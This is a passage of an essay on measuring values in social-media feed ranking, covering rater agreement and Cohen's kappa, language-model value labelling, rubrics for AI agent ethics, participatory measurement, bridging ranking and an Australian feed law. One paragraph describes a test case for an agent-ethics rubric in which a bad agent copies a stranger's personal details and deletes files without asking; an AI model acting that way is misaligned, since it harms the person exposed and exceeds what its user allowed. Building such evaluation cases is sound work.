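The way an operator changes a feed matters too. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that "fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He likes recommendations that tell him about a new book in his field, but objects to those that exploit ignorance or short attention. By this definition, a feed built to exploit impulses can be more manipulative than one built on what users say they would ideally read. But an operator who reorders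 the feed to improve people without telling them also bypasses their judgement. The charge of paternalism is much weaker if the operator tells users about the change and lets them switch it off.

Standards based on a user's preferences don't protect people who never open the app. Suppose a user enjoys a cruel rumour about her neighbour, says she wants more of them, has no regrets a year later and would feel the same if she knew every fact. All four kinds of preference favour showing her the rumour, but the neighbour could still reasonably object. According to an essay published by Stanford HAI, engagement, surveys and measures of well-being all centre on the individual user, so a feed meant to serve other values has to include those values directly.

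Users can also harm one another when each gets exactly what she prefers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people share a platform and each gains 2 points of benefit from having angry posts ranked first in her own feed. Each person who does this encourages others to write more angry posts, which takes 0.01 points from every user, including her. Choosing the angry feed therefore leaves her 1.99 points better off, whatever the others choose. But if all 1,000 choose it, each ends up with 2 − 1,000 × 0.01 = −8 points. Full information would not prevent this, because each user would still do better by choosing the angry feed even if she knew the total effect. They might all vote for a platform that ranks such posts lower, but that is a preference about everyone's feed, and an operator who follows it will have to show each user fewer angry posts than she would choose for her own.

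## Does agreement among raters show that the right thing is measured?

A feed that gives users what they prefer can still hurt a neighbour who never opens the app. To protect her, the operator could stop asking what users want and instead have raters judge each post using a rubric, a written guide that lists what to look for and what earns each score. On a rubric for informativeness, a post might score 0 if it tells local readers nothing they need, 1 if it is useful but leaves out an important fact, and 2 if they can act on it straight away.

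If two raters' scores nearly always match, the rubric is reliable, at least with these raters and these posts. But raters who always preferred the longer post would agree just as well, so agreement doesn't show that the rubric measures the right thing.

### How much agreement is luck?

Even the amount of agreement is easy to overstate. Suppose the raters sort 100 posts into "worth showing" and "not worth showing":

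| | Rater B: worth showing | Rater B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: worth showing | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: not | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 posts. But both of them accept nearly everything, so they would often agree even if they never read a word. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

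If the raters gave out their verdicts at random, in the same proportions as in the table, both would accept a post with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656. Both would reject it with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156. Chance agreement is therefore 0.7812, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.7812)/(1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31.

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. These two raters achieved a little under a third of the possible improvement on chance. Their kappa is low because, as the table shows, they both rejected only 5 of the 20 posts that at least one of them rejected. An operator who hired raters to catch worthless posts should worry about that, and could not have learned it from the 85 per cent agreement rate alone.

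Kappa also depends on the mix of posts. If the raters had both accepted 45 posts and both rejected 40, and split 8 and 7 on the rest as before, they would still have agreed on 85 per cent of posts, but kappa would have been about 0.70. So a pair of raters with a kappa of 0.70 on one set of posts was not necessarily more careful than a pair with 0.31 on another.

### Turning a definition into a prompt

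Raters cannot read a thousand posts for every user, so the operator may have a language model apply his rubric instead. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) did this with a library of values in *Alexandria*. Alexandria is a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by the values she wants to see more or less of.

The researchers began with 145 values from six published lists, three from psychology and three from work on social media and recommender systems. Two of them removed any value that a reader could not find in a single post, such as diversity of content, which only a whole feed can have. They also removed values that depended heavily on the individual reader, reasoning that ordinary personalisation could handle those. This left 111 values.

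They then turned each definition into an instruction. A study of the Chinese platform Weibo, for example, had defined "caring for others" with reference to posts by tourism marketers. Kolluri and colleagues cut the reference to marketers and kept the part about users expressing concern for other people's health and happiness. A language model receives the definition and scores each post 0 if it does not reflect the concept or if this is unclear, 1 if it reflects the concept weakly, and 2 if it does so strongly. The researchers then ran the model on posts from 100 people's feeds and merged values whose labels were strongly correlated (0.6 or above), keeping whichever came first in the list. The finished library has 78 values. The extension sorts posts by a weighted sum of their scores, using weights the user chooses.

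Several of these steps involve judgements that an agreement figure would not show. Scoring unclear cases as 0 means that a satirical post about the flood defences that the model cannot understand counts the same as a post with no relevant content. The merging is also hard to interpret. Labels for two values may be correlated because the values usually occur together or because the model cannot tell them apart, and dropping one is harmless only in the first case.

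### Is the model better than a person?

To validate the labels, Kolluri and colleagues picked 12 values, two from each list, and about 30 posts for each. Five people in the United States scored every post on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers averaged the five scores, rounded the result to a whole number and treated it as the correct answer. In 81.2 per cent of cases, the model agreed with the rounded average on whether the value was present at all. The model's scores were off by 0.45 on average, while individual people's were off by 0.61. The model had the smaller error for ten of the 12 values.

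This is fairly good evidence that the model can predict a group of American raters' average reading of a post about as well as one more rater would, which is useful to an operator with millions of posts. But the comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers compared it with the rounded average of all five raters, and each rater with the unrounded average of the other four.

Suppose the five people score a post 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. Their average is 0.8, which rounds to 1, so a model that answers 1 has no error. Each person who said 0 has an error of 1, because the other four scores average 1. Each person who said 2 has an error of 1.5, because the other four average 0.5. The average human error is therefore 1.2, while the model gets a perfect score for an answer that all five people would call wrong, on a post where they disagreed about whether the value was present at all.

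Agreement also varies between values, which the averages don't show. For "knowledge, informativeness", the value closest to the operator's goal, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the model and the rounded human average agreed on 22 of 30 posts, with the value rated present in 19 and absent in 3. That gives a kappa of about 0.29, slightly below the kappa for the pair of raters in the table, even though the model's error on this value was well below that of individual people (0.40 against 0.63). Thirty posts are too few for a precise estimate, but the two results are compatible, because a model can have a lower error than a single rater and still agree only modestly with the group if the raters disagree a lot.

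The model did worst on "restraint", with an error of 0.75 compared with 0.63 for individuals. In a separate experiment with 257 people, "restraint" was one of the few values that users consistently wanted less of. The extension would therefore move posts down people's feeds based on its least accurate labels.

The validation also doesn't test whether the average reading is correct. Suppose a post falsely announces that the tap water is safe after a flood. Five strangers who can't check the claim may all score it 2 for informativeness, and a model that predicts their scores will do the same. The model's measured error would be zero, but the user might drink unsafe water.

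### Would the model agree with itself?

A language model can also appear reliable because it repeats itself. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, had eight models choose between two values, such as security and tradition, in thousands of dilemmas. When Lee repeated some of the questions three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 91.7 to 98.6 per cent of the time. Lee also had each model write sets of five different stories around the same pair of values, with the same setting and stakes. The models made the same choice in all five stories in only 57.4 to 69.2 per cent of the sets.

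The gap is smaller than it looks, because five answers are less likely to all match than two. A model with an independent 92 per cent chance of giving its usual answer to each story would give five matching answers in only about 66 per cent of the sets, though any two of its answers would match about 85 per cent of the time. That 85 per cent is still lower than the repeat figures, so the wording of a case seems to affect the choice. An operator learns little from getting the same score twice with the same prompt and post, and would learn more by rewording the post or the rubric in ways that should not change the score.

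### When people read the same post differently

Kolluri and colleagues treated the average human reading as the truth and each person's distance from it as error. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, doubt that disagreement about values is mostly error. They had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts from real X feeds, on a scale from 0 to 6, for how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's 19 basic values, the same list used in the later study of X's ranking. The data cover 5,211 posts. One post said that not every disability is visible. All its raters thought it strongly expressed concern for everyone's welfare, and none thought it expressed tradition. But some saw a clear call for humility about judging others, while others saw hardly any humility in it.

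For each post, the researchers compared two people's rankings of the 19 values. The average rank correlation was only 0.201. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because participants had to pass attention checks, complete a short training and answer test questions before they could start. For eight of the values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether she would see it in a post.

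Epstein and colleagues warn against taking 0.201 at face value, because their measure is very strict. If one person gives a post a 1 for caring and 0 for everything else, and another gives it a 1 for humility and 0 for everything else, they agree on 17 values out of 19, yet their correlation is about −0.05. When both give 0 for everything they agree completely, but a correlation cannot be calculated and the case drops out. The figures are more informative when compared with one another:

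| Compared with one person's reading of a post | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts where people mostly agreed | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

An operator who used the untrained model would get labels that users agreed with less than they agree with a random stranger.

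To adjust the model to each person, the researchers needed a short questionnaire to learn how that person reads posts. They first had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how the raters differed. For each of the top 25 patterns, they turned the most characteristic combination into a question, such as how far a given post reflects equality. Everyone in the main study answered these 25 questions. For each value, a further model used a person's answers and the trained GPT-4o's scores for a new post to predict how that person would rate it.

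The 25 patterns accounted for 86 per cent of the variation among the 51 people. This is less impressive than it sounds, since a group of 51 can have at most 50 such patterns. The predictions also worked on posts the model had not seen, which is better evidence, though the gain from 0.294 to 0.334 is modest.

If people read posts differently for reasons of their own, averaging more raters' answers will not bring the operator closer to a correct one, because the average may match nobody's reading. A model adjusted to each user suits a feed that users set up for themselves. It helps much less if the operator wants to announce that the whole feed has become more caring, since he would have to say by whose reading. A personal model may also predict perfectly that a user will see a threat against his opponents as an act of loyalty. The operator would then know how the user reads the post, but not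 whether anyone should promote it.

### Does reliability belong to the rubric or to the concept?

Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026) think a good enough rubric can deal with such disagreement. Their paper, *EEFA*, presents a scheme for judging the ethical behaviour of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as managing someone's email with little supervision. They answer the objection that ethics is too subjective to measure reliably by saying that reliability is "a property of a well-specified rubric, not of the construct itself" ("construct" means the concept being measured).

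Pallikala and Hariprasad's rubric has five dimensions: preserving the user's control, avoiding harm, honesty, privacy and accountability. Each has four or five sub-criteria, which a rater scores 0, 1 or 2 from the record of what the agent did. A dimension's score is the share of possible points the agent earned, multiplied by ten. An agent that gets 2, 1, 2 and 1 on the four sub-criteria for user control has 6 points out of 8 and scores 7.5. The overall score is a weighted average of the five dimension scores. Pallikala and Hariprasad want two trained raters to reach a kappa of at least 0.70, but they have not yet tested whether raters can.

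A better rubric can raise agreement. "Did the agent ask before deleting the file?" is easier to answer consistently than "Did the agent respect the user's autonomy?" But agreement also depends on the concept being rated. The participants in *Whose Values?* had the same training and used the same scale throughout, yet individuals were nearly four times as far from the consensus on humility as on personal security. Part of that gap may exist because few posts mention personal security and everybody scores the rest 0. Even so, rewriting the instructions is unlikely to make humility as easy to identify as whether an agent asked before deleting a file.

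A determined rubric writer can nearly always get agreement by measuring something else. Suppose the operator is tired of arguments about informativeness and gives a post one point for naming a place and one for containing a number:

| Post | Names a place | Contains a number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall at 6 Mill Lane has 14,212 bricks | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Mill Lane will flood at 6 tonight | Yes | Yes | 2 |
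| Our choir sang 9 songs in Leeds | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Do not drink the tap water until further notice | No | No | 0 |

Any two careful raters will agree on every post, so kappa is 1. The rubric is perfectly reliable, but it ranks a brick count above a warning about poisoned water. If the operator added the question "Would a resident be worse off for not knowing this?", the rubric would be much closer to what he means by informative, but his raters would start disagreeing again.

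The EEFA formula has a similar weakness, although the rubric is far more sensible. Avoiding harm has a weight of 25 per cent, so an agent that scores 0 on it and 10 on everything else gets 7.5 overall and beats an agent that scores 7 on all five dimensions. Two raters could agree about every sub-criterion and still both think the wrong agent had won. Pallikala and Hariprasad call their weights a design choice and say the scores do not replace an analysis of the risks in a particular field. They would also revise the scheme if its scores failed to separate good from bad behaviour in cases built for the purpose. In one such case, an agent adding up invoices finds a stranger's personal details in the same folder. A bad agent copies the details and deletes files without asking. This case can test validity because nearly everyone already agrees which agent behaved badly.

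### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

Raters cannot appeal to such prior agreement in harder cases. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that no benchmark can show whether a system is ethical. A benchmark is a set of test cases with a metric for scoring the answers. The paper's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident, for instance its passengers or some pedestrians. Engineers could score a car's software by how closely its choices match the average player's. That score would measure agreement with the players' opinions, but because of Hume's gap, those opinions don't establish what the car ought to do. LaCroix and Luccioni add that philosophers design such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, so the dilemmas were never meant to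 have a set of correct answers.

Their general argument runs as follows:

1. To benchmark ethics, testers need correct answers to compare a system's answers with.
2. There are correct answers only if moral realism is true, and testers can use them only if they know what they are.
3. Philosophers disagree about whether moral realism is true.
4. So anyone who benchmarks ethics is taking a contested claim for granted.

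They think the project would fail even if realism were true, because no set of test cases can cover the endless rare situations the world can produce. Mishandling a strange situation is more serious for a car, which may kill someone, than for a chess program, which may lose the game.

The argument about rare situations proves less than its proponents want. Engineers cannot test a car's brakes on every road in every weather, but that does not make brake tests worthless. A high score is likewise incomplete evidence, and it does not justify saying that a system will behave well everywhere.

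The second premise is also too strong. On the constructivist and relativist views, moral questions can have correct answers even if realism is false. A tester also needs no theory of ethics if she only checks whether an agent follows a stated rule, such as asking before it deletes a file. LaCroix and Luccioni leave room for such tests when they suggest that researchers talk about "values" instead of "ethics", because researchers would then have to say which values they mean and whose they are. Their argument does count against presenting a score as a measure of how ethical a system is without saying by what standard.

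Raters can agree even when there is no correct answer, as when everyone in a room likes the same song, and they can disagree when there is one. A kappa of 0.70 would show that people can apply the EEFA rubric consistently. LaCroix and Luccioni can accept that, so their dispute with Pallikala and Hariprasad is smaller than it seems.

### What evidence of validity would look like

If agreement is not enough, the operator needs other evidence that his rubric captures informativeness. Maia, in *Normative validity*, a draft paper about measures of poverty, goes through the kinds that social scientists use. Applied to the feed, they would be:

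- **Content:** the rubric covers what the concept includes. The operator could ask flood officials and residents what it leaves out.
- **Convergence and discrimination:** scores go together with other measures of the same thing and not with measures of different things. Posts with high scores should leave readers able to answer more questions about the flood, and the scores should not simply follow the length of the post.
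- **Fit with known causes and effects:** if clear warnings help people to prepare, people who read high-scoring warnings should be better prepared than people who read low-scoring ones.

Kolluri and colleagues collected some evidence about content by asking participants who had seen only one of the six lists which values it lacked. Two researchers then checked 84 of the replies against the full library and counted a value as covered only if both thought it was, which was the case for 55 replies. The missing values included material wealth and matters of identity. The researchers' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.49, so even deciding whether a list contains a value takes some interpretation.

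Gaps in what is measured can affect a whole field. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues reviewed 791 measures of how well AI systems follow ethical principles, taken from 257 papers. About 90 per cent dealt with fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest covered the other seven principles, including dignity and freedom. Averaging all the measures would therefore reveal very little about dignity, however well the raters agreed.

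### Normative validity and the measurement of poverty

A rubric might pass all these tests and still rest on a value judgement that few people would accept. Maia's paper is about this problem. It borrows the term "normative validity" from Alexandrova for how well a measure captures the moral and political side of a concept. The evidence for normative validity is mainly arguments, some of which can be made exact.

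In a hypothetical town of four people, the poverty line is 100 pounds a week. Two people earn well above it, and the table shows three possible situations for the other two. A person's gap is her shortfall as a share of the poverty line. Both averages include all four people, and the two who are not poor have a gap of zero.

| Incomes of the two poor people | Share of people who are poor | Average gap | Average squared gap |
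|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 20 and 50 | 50% | 0.325 | 0.2225 |
| 20 and 80 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Any two statisticians with the same data would fill in this table identically, so all three measures are perfectly reliable. But the share of people who are poor, like the traditional count of people below the line, does not rise when a poor person loses 30 pounds. The average gap does rise, but it is the same for incomes of 50 and 50 as for incomes of 20 and 80. The third measure squares the gaps, which gives more weight to people far below the line, so it is higher for the unequal pair. Economists state requirements like these, that a measure should rise when a poor person loses income or when incomes among the poor become more unequal, as formal conditions and prove which measures satisfy them.

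The operator can do the same with informativeness. He might require that a post's score fall if someone replaces a true statement in it with a false one. His rubric of places and numbers fails this test, because a post that says Mill Lane will flood at 9 gets the same 2 points as one that correctly says 6. Anyone can run this check on thousands of altered posts and count the failures. The count measures how often the rubric violates the condition, but people still have to argue about whether the condition is a good one.

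Moral and statistical evidence can also conflict. Maia describes a dispute over a poverty index for Latin America that combines 13 indicators of housing, basic services, living standards, education, and employment and social protection. Héctor Catalán and David Gordon objected that the indicators did not behave statistically like the effects of one underlying condition. The index's designers, María Santos and Pablo Villatoro, answered that they had chosen things whose absence people in the region regard as a serious deprivation, and had never claimed to measure one underlying condition.

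Which of them is right depends on what the index is for. If a lack of schooling is part of what people object to in poverty, it would be strange to drop education just because it is weakly correlated with housing. But an economist who wants to know what causes poverty has good reason to avoid an index that mixes conditions with different causes. Similarly, the operator could require posts to be novel, accurate and useful even if these qualities are hardly correlated, as long as he did not treat their total as a single cause of users coming back.

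Maia asks designers to make clear where they have made value judgements, and to defend the content and source of each against alternatives. They don't have to prove the judgements true, since measurement would then have to wait for moral philosophy. The source might be a moral theory, a survey, a public deliberation, a long-standing agreement such as a declaration of rights, the usual practice of a discipline or the researcher's own intuition. These demands are reasonable, and many published rubrics would fail to meet them. But a designer could meet them by defending a bad judgement well, so "validity" may be too strong a word for what meeting them establishes. For designers who care about democratic legitimacy, Maia recommends surveys, deliberation and long-standing agreements over the other sources. Before writing the rubric, an operator who followed this advice would ask the people by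 the river, including those who don't use his app, what they need to know from a warning.

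## Can a fair procedure settle which standard to use?

Suppose the operator asks the people by the river what they need from a warning, and they disagree. Some want the expected water depth in each street. Others say that figures confuse them and they only want to be told whether to leave. No fact about the river shows which group's rubric he should use. But if he lets the residents decide by a fair procedure, the losers may still accept the result.

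How much a fair procedure can achieve depends on whether there is a right answer independent of the procedure. Rawls contrasted criminal trials with lotteries. A trial is supposed to convict only the guilty, but even a fair one sometimes convicts an innocent person. In a fair lottery, nobody deserved to win before the draw, so whoever wins is the right winner. A realist about values will think choosing a standard is more like a trial. A constructivist can see it as closer to a lottery, because she thinks a principle is correct if people would accept it under suitable conditions.

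People also want more from a procedure than fairness. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out that tossing a coin treats every option equally, yet hardly anyone would want to make laws that way. If the operator tossed a coin between the two rubrics, he would be fair to both groups but would ignore everything they know about floods.

### Alexandrova's three rules

Alexandrova uses "procedural objectivity" to mean the trustworthiness that comes from a good process. A process has it if it is transparent, legitimate, and hard for any person or group to hijack. She thinks there can be good procedures for dealing with values, though many people have thought that procedural objectivity required keeping values out so that a result would not depend on anyone's point of view. Such procedures give people a reason to trust the value judgements behind a measure, but not necessarily the rest of the research,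 which may still be careless.

Open debate among scientists is not enough for this, in her view. Researchers already use many competing definitions of well-being, but they often pick one because it is easy to use or because their colleagues use it, and nobody has to challenge the choice on moral grounds. She therefore proposes three rules:

1. Unearth the value presuppositions in methods and measures.
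2. Check whether the finding survives disagreement about those values.
3. If it does not, consult the relevant parties.

Following the first rule may take only a sentence in an article's methods section. It is harder if the researchers have no theory of what they are measuring. Some measure child well-being with an index of infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. Nobody thinks child well-being consists in these statistics, but most researchers never say what it does consist in. An operator who averages clicks, shares and survey answers into a "quality score" hasn't said what quality consists in either.

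The second rule can make it unnecessary to argue over definitions. If a new ranking shows users more posts that are new to them and more that are useful, an analyst who defines "informative" as new and one who defines it as useful can both call it an improvement. Somebody still has to decide which definitions to check. Alexandrova's own example is a measure of child well-being that holds under all the major theories accepted in contemporary Western society, but people elsewhere may want other theories included.

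Her example of consultation is "What matters to you?", a countrywide inquiry that Britain's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published possible measures of national well-being and asked whether they covered the right areas of life, gave each area the right scope, and struck the right balance between objective and subjective measures. The final measure included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, as well as life expectancy and educational achievement. The office dealt with the experts' disagreements by including as many items as it practically could.

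Alexandrova concedes that the measure has problems but thinks its values arguably passed a fair public test. There are two reasons for doubt. People chose whether to fill in the online questionnaire, so those with time and a strong interest probably had more influence than others. And without weights, a minister cannot tell from a long list of indicators whether the country is better off if life satisfaction rises while life expectancy falls.

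Her own proposal would deal with the first problem. She wants researchers to adapt deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of the public hears from experts and discusses a question in small groups with a trained moderator. The participants would include scholars of well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use the results and a sample of the people their decisions will affect. They would compare definitions of well-being and try to agree on one, using voting rules they had chosen themselves. She admits that this would be expensive and might not work.

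### Developing a measure with a charity's clients

*Democratising Measurement*, by Alexandrova and Fabian, describes an attempt to involve people more deeply. They think researchers who use a thick concept can turn it into a technical term, make the value judgement themselves, or make it through a legitimate political process. They accept the first option for highly theoretical work, and the second if a result holds on any definition. They recommend the political process when the research is likely to affect people's lives. In Britain, for example, economists who measured well-being by life satisfaction identified mental illness as its strongest determinant and recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy. Such a recommendation can redirect public spending, and officials might make therapy a condition of unemployment benefits.

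A measure can look democratic even if nobody was consulted about it. Advocates of life satisfaction call it democratic because each person judges her life by whatever matters to her. But Alexandrova and Fabian point out that nobody asked those people whether a score from 1 to 10 captures their idea of well-being. A platform that asks users whether a post was worth their time can make the same mistake, since the users did not choose the question.

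Alexandrova and Fabian worked with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial trouble with grants and advice on welfare benefits. It wanted to know what "thriving" means for people in that position and whether its work helped them to thrive. The project had several stages:

- The charity sent a survey to the readers of its newsletter, and 1,550 people who used its services replied. They described what thriving meant to them and what others misunderstood about it.
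- A working group gave equal representation to people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity, the charity's staff, and scholars of thriving and poverty.
- Each member interviewed at least one person from each of the other two groups. The academics looked for common themes in the 23 interviews, and the whole group debated them until it agreed on a preliminary theory.
- The charity's board commented on the theory. Twelve more people with experience of financial hardship then examined it at a workshop, where they mostly asked for changes to the wording.
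- The organisers sent the final report to the newsletter's readers for their endorsement.

The project paid the London living wage to the participants from outside the university and planned to credit them as co-authors. The chair also drew up rules to stop anyone from dominating the discussion.

The group's task was to develop a measure. It produced a theory of thriving under financial insecurity and some possible survey questions, but not a validated scale. The partners realised that no single measure would suit all of the charity's work. Turn2us had found that long surveys about people's capabilities were too much to ask of someone desperate for money, and that standard well-being questions barely registered the changes its help made.

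The project therefore shows that people with very different kinds of knowledge can agree on what a thick concept means, but not that they can measure it. It is also unclear how representative the agreement was, since the surveys reached only readers of the charity's newsletter.

Statistical testing might have undone some of the participants' choices anyway. In health research, patients who help write a questionnaire may insist on a question about an ability they consider crucial to their quality of life. Specialists may then drop that question because its answers don't have the right statistical properties. Alexandrova and Fabian want patients to have a say at this stage too, and accept that the resulting measure may be technically weaker. How much weaker it can be and still be useful depends on how people use it.

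### Whose values should count?

Turn2us gave a say to the people closest to its work. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder thinks scientists should instead rely on the values of the public or its elected representatives, except for anti-democratic values such as racism. He worries that the public will lose trust in science if scientists adapt their value judgements to particular groups. As Ohnesorge summarises his position, measures of health-related quality of life should reflect egalitarian values because most citizens hold egalitarian views about health.

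Health economists face this choice when they put a number on how bad it is to live with a condition. People who have a disability often rate their quality of life higher than other people imagine it. The public's ratings may reflect ignorance of what the condition is like, while patients' ratings may understate a loss to which they have adapted. Public health services also use these numbers to help decide which treatments to buy, so taxpayers and patients with other conditions have an interest in them.

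Neither group should always prevail. A charity that wants to know whether it is helping its clients has a good reason to use their idea of thriving. A government that divides money between regions needs one measure for all of them, and the people of one region can't fairly choose it alone. Similarly, with a feed, people who live by the river should have the most say about what makes a flood warning clear. But everyone who uses the city's feeds should have a say in whether flood warnings displace other posts, and the treatment of false rumours also affects people who don't use the app.

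### Ohnesorge's dilemma

Ohnesorge thinks that Schroeder and the advocates of participation share an untested assumption. They assume that researchers could turn a concept into a quantity in many different ways, so that each group or country could have a measure based on its own values. By a quantity he means something that researchers are justified in measuring on at least an interval scale. His argument has three premises:

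1. **Scientists should align the value-laden choices in a quantitative measure with the values of stakeholders.** This is the view he is testing.
2. **To quantify something, scientists have to change the definition and scope of the concept they started with.** Physicists did this with temperature, and seismologists did it when they stopped defining an earthquake's size by its effects on the surface.
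3. **Frequently, the new quantity cannot serve the stakeholder values that the old concept served.** Residents wanted to know where the ground would shake badly, and a single number for the whole earthquake was little help with that.

It follows that scientists frequently should not quantify. Ohnesorge presents this conclusion as a dilemma for people who want both quantities and alignment with stakeholders, not as something his readers must accept. To avoid it, those people have to reject one of the premises. He leans toward rejecting the first. He wants a different test of legitimacy, which would let scientists make choices that stakeholders had not wanted as long as the resulting measure served the stakeholders' interests in the medium or long term. He leaves the details of that test to later work.

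The second premise is well supported, since historians have found such changes of meaning in several successful cases. The third is much less secure, because one case can show that the conflict is possible but not that it is frequent. Even in that case, the long failure to turn intensity into a quantity doesn't prove that nobody could have done it.

Ohnesorge could fairly reply that his opponents have no successful case. The Turn2us project doesn't count, because it produced no scale, and researchers still dispute whether well-being is a quantity. So there is one example against the assumption and none for it. That is a good reason to stop taking the assumption for granted, but weak evidence of how often it fails.

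Defenders of participation can also point to the later revival of intensity scales. If two measures can coexist, residents can use their own concept while theorists use the quantity. An operator could likewise keep the residents' rubric for flood warnings even if his engineers found a neater variable that predicted who would prepare for a flood. But people may neglect the measure with the less impressive numbers, as they did for decades with intensity.

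Some defenders could accept the conclusion. Alexandrova and Fabian allow that a participatory process may end with no measure, and that well-being may not be quantifiable. Many decisions need only a ranking or a pass mark, so stakeholders may lose very little by giving up an interval scale. The dilemma is serious only for people who insist on a true quantity.

### Ranking by approval across a divide

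A feed's operator can consult people about his rubric once a year, but not about every post. He could instead build a procedure into the ranking itself by promoting posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. The researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed the term "bridging-based ranking" for this in 2022.

Suppose a town is divided over a new flood barrier. Of the operator's 1,000 users, 700 support it and 300 oppose it. The table shows what share of each side approves of each of four posts.

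| Post | Supporters | Opponents | All users | Lower of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a rescued dog | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| "The barrier's opponents have blood on their hands" | 90% | 5% | 64.5% | 5% |
| Times of tonight's high water | 60% | 55% | 58.5% | 55% |
| The barrier will push water into a caravan park where 40 families live | 15% | 85% | 36% | 15% |

If the operator ranks by total approval, the attack on the opponents comes second, because the opponents are too few to outvote the people who enjoy it. If he ranks by the lower of the two sides' approval, the attack drops to last and the high-water times move up to second.

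X's Community Notes uses a related method to decide which explanatory notes to attach to posts. Nobody tells the software which side a rater is on. In the core of the published method, it looks for a pattern in past ratings and fits an equation of this form:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

If people like a note mainly because it suits their side, the last term accounts for most of their approval, and the note gets little credit for helpfulness. A simplified version for the posts about the barrier puts supporters at +1 and opponents at −1 and ignores differences in generosity. The approval that remains after removing the effect of position is then halfway between the two sides' figures, which is 57.5 per cent for the high-water times and 47.5 per cent for the attack.

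Bridging is attractive because the operator doesn't have to say which side is right, but he still makes several value judgements. He lets 300 opponents have as much influence as 700 supporters, which gives equal weight to each side instead of each user. He also has to decide which division matters. If he split the same users by age, and each age group contained 70 per cent supporters, every post would get the same approval from both groups and the attack would return to second place. When software finds the division, this choice is less visible, but someone still decided to look for the pattern that best explains past ratings.

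Approval across a divide is also a poor guide to importance. The post about the dog comes first under both rankings. The post about the caravan park may be true and matters a lot to 40 families, but most supporters of the barrier don't want to see it. Bridging improves its position by ranking it above the attack, but a feed with room for only two posts would still leave it out. News of an injustice often divides people, so a feed that relied on bridging alone could hide it for the same reason a feed ranked by likes hid the Ferguson protests.

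The operator might do better to use bridging to choose the rubric rather than the posts. Supporters and opponents may agree that a warning should be accurate and say what to do, even if they react differently to particular warnings. He could then apply the rubric both groups approved to the post about the caravan park, whether or not most users liked it.

### Letting users choose who ranks their feed

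Users who can't agree on a standard could each choose their own. In 2020, Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed "middleware", a system in which independent companies or organisations would rank the posts on a large platform and each user would choose whose ranking to see. The social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to feeds that other users have built. A user by the river could choose a local newspaper's ranking, while her cousin could choose one from a service that specialised in weddings.

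This procedure needs no majority, so nobody is outvoted, and a dissatisfied user can leave a provider without leaving her friends. But she can choose well only if she knows what the providers do. Two providers may both advertise "the most informative feed" but define "informative" differently. The conditional form would help. A provider could state that it counts a post as informative if trained raters judge it accurate and useful to local residents, and publish how often its top ten posts met that standard. An auditor could check the figure, and the user could decide whether she cared about the standard.

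Competition might still reward the provider that is best at holding people's attention, particularly if providers earn money from advertising. Each user's choice also affects other people. If everyone picks a provider that ranks angry posts first, they can all end up worse off, and the neighbour who is the subject of a rumour cannot choose which provider other people use. The platform could require every provider to demote dangerous rumours, but it would then need another procedure to decide what that rule should say, and many people would want an elected parliament to take part.

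### Laws about the default feed

On 8 September 2026, the Australian government published a draft law that would let users choose between two kinds of feed. Under a measure described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice over their default feed. Users could receive posts recommended by an algorithm or opt out. Those who opted out would see posts only from friends and creators they had chosen to follow, according to The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules*.

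Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* confirms that the right to opt out survived. The law takes effect 12 months after passing, and the choice of feed is for people over 16, according to Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*. Companies that break the law could be fined up to 5 per cent of global revenue or about 109 million Australian dollars, whichever is greater.

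The effect of the law will depend on what happens to people who ignore the notice. In the YouGov survey of Americans, 46 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones, which leaves 28 per cent with neither preference. Suppose the first two groups act on their preferences and everyone else dismisses the notice:

| Feed that people get if they do nothing | Share with an algorithmic feed | Share with a chronological feed |
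|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 54% | 46% |
| Chronological | 26% | 74% |

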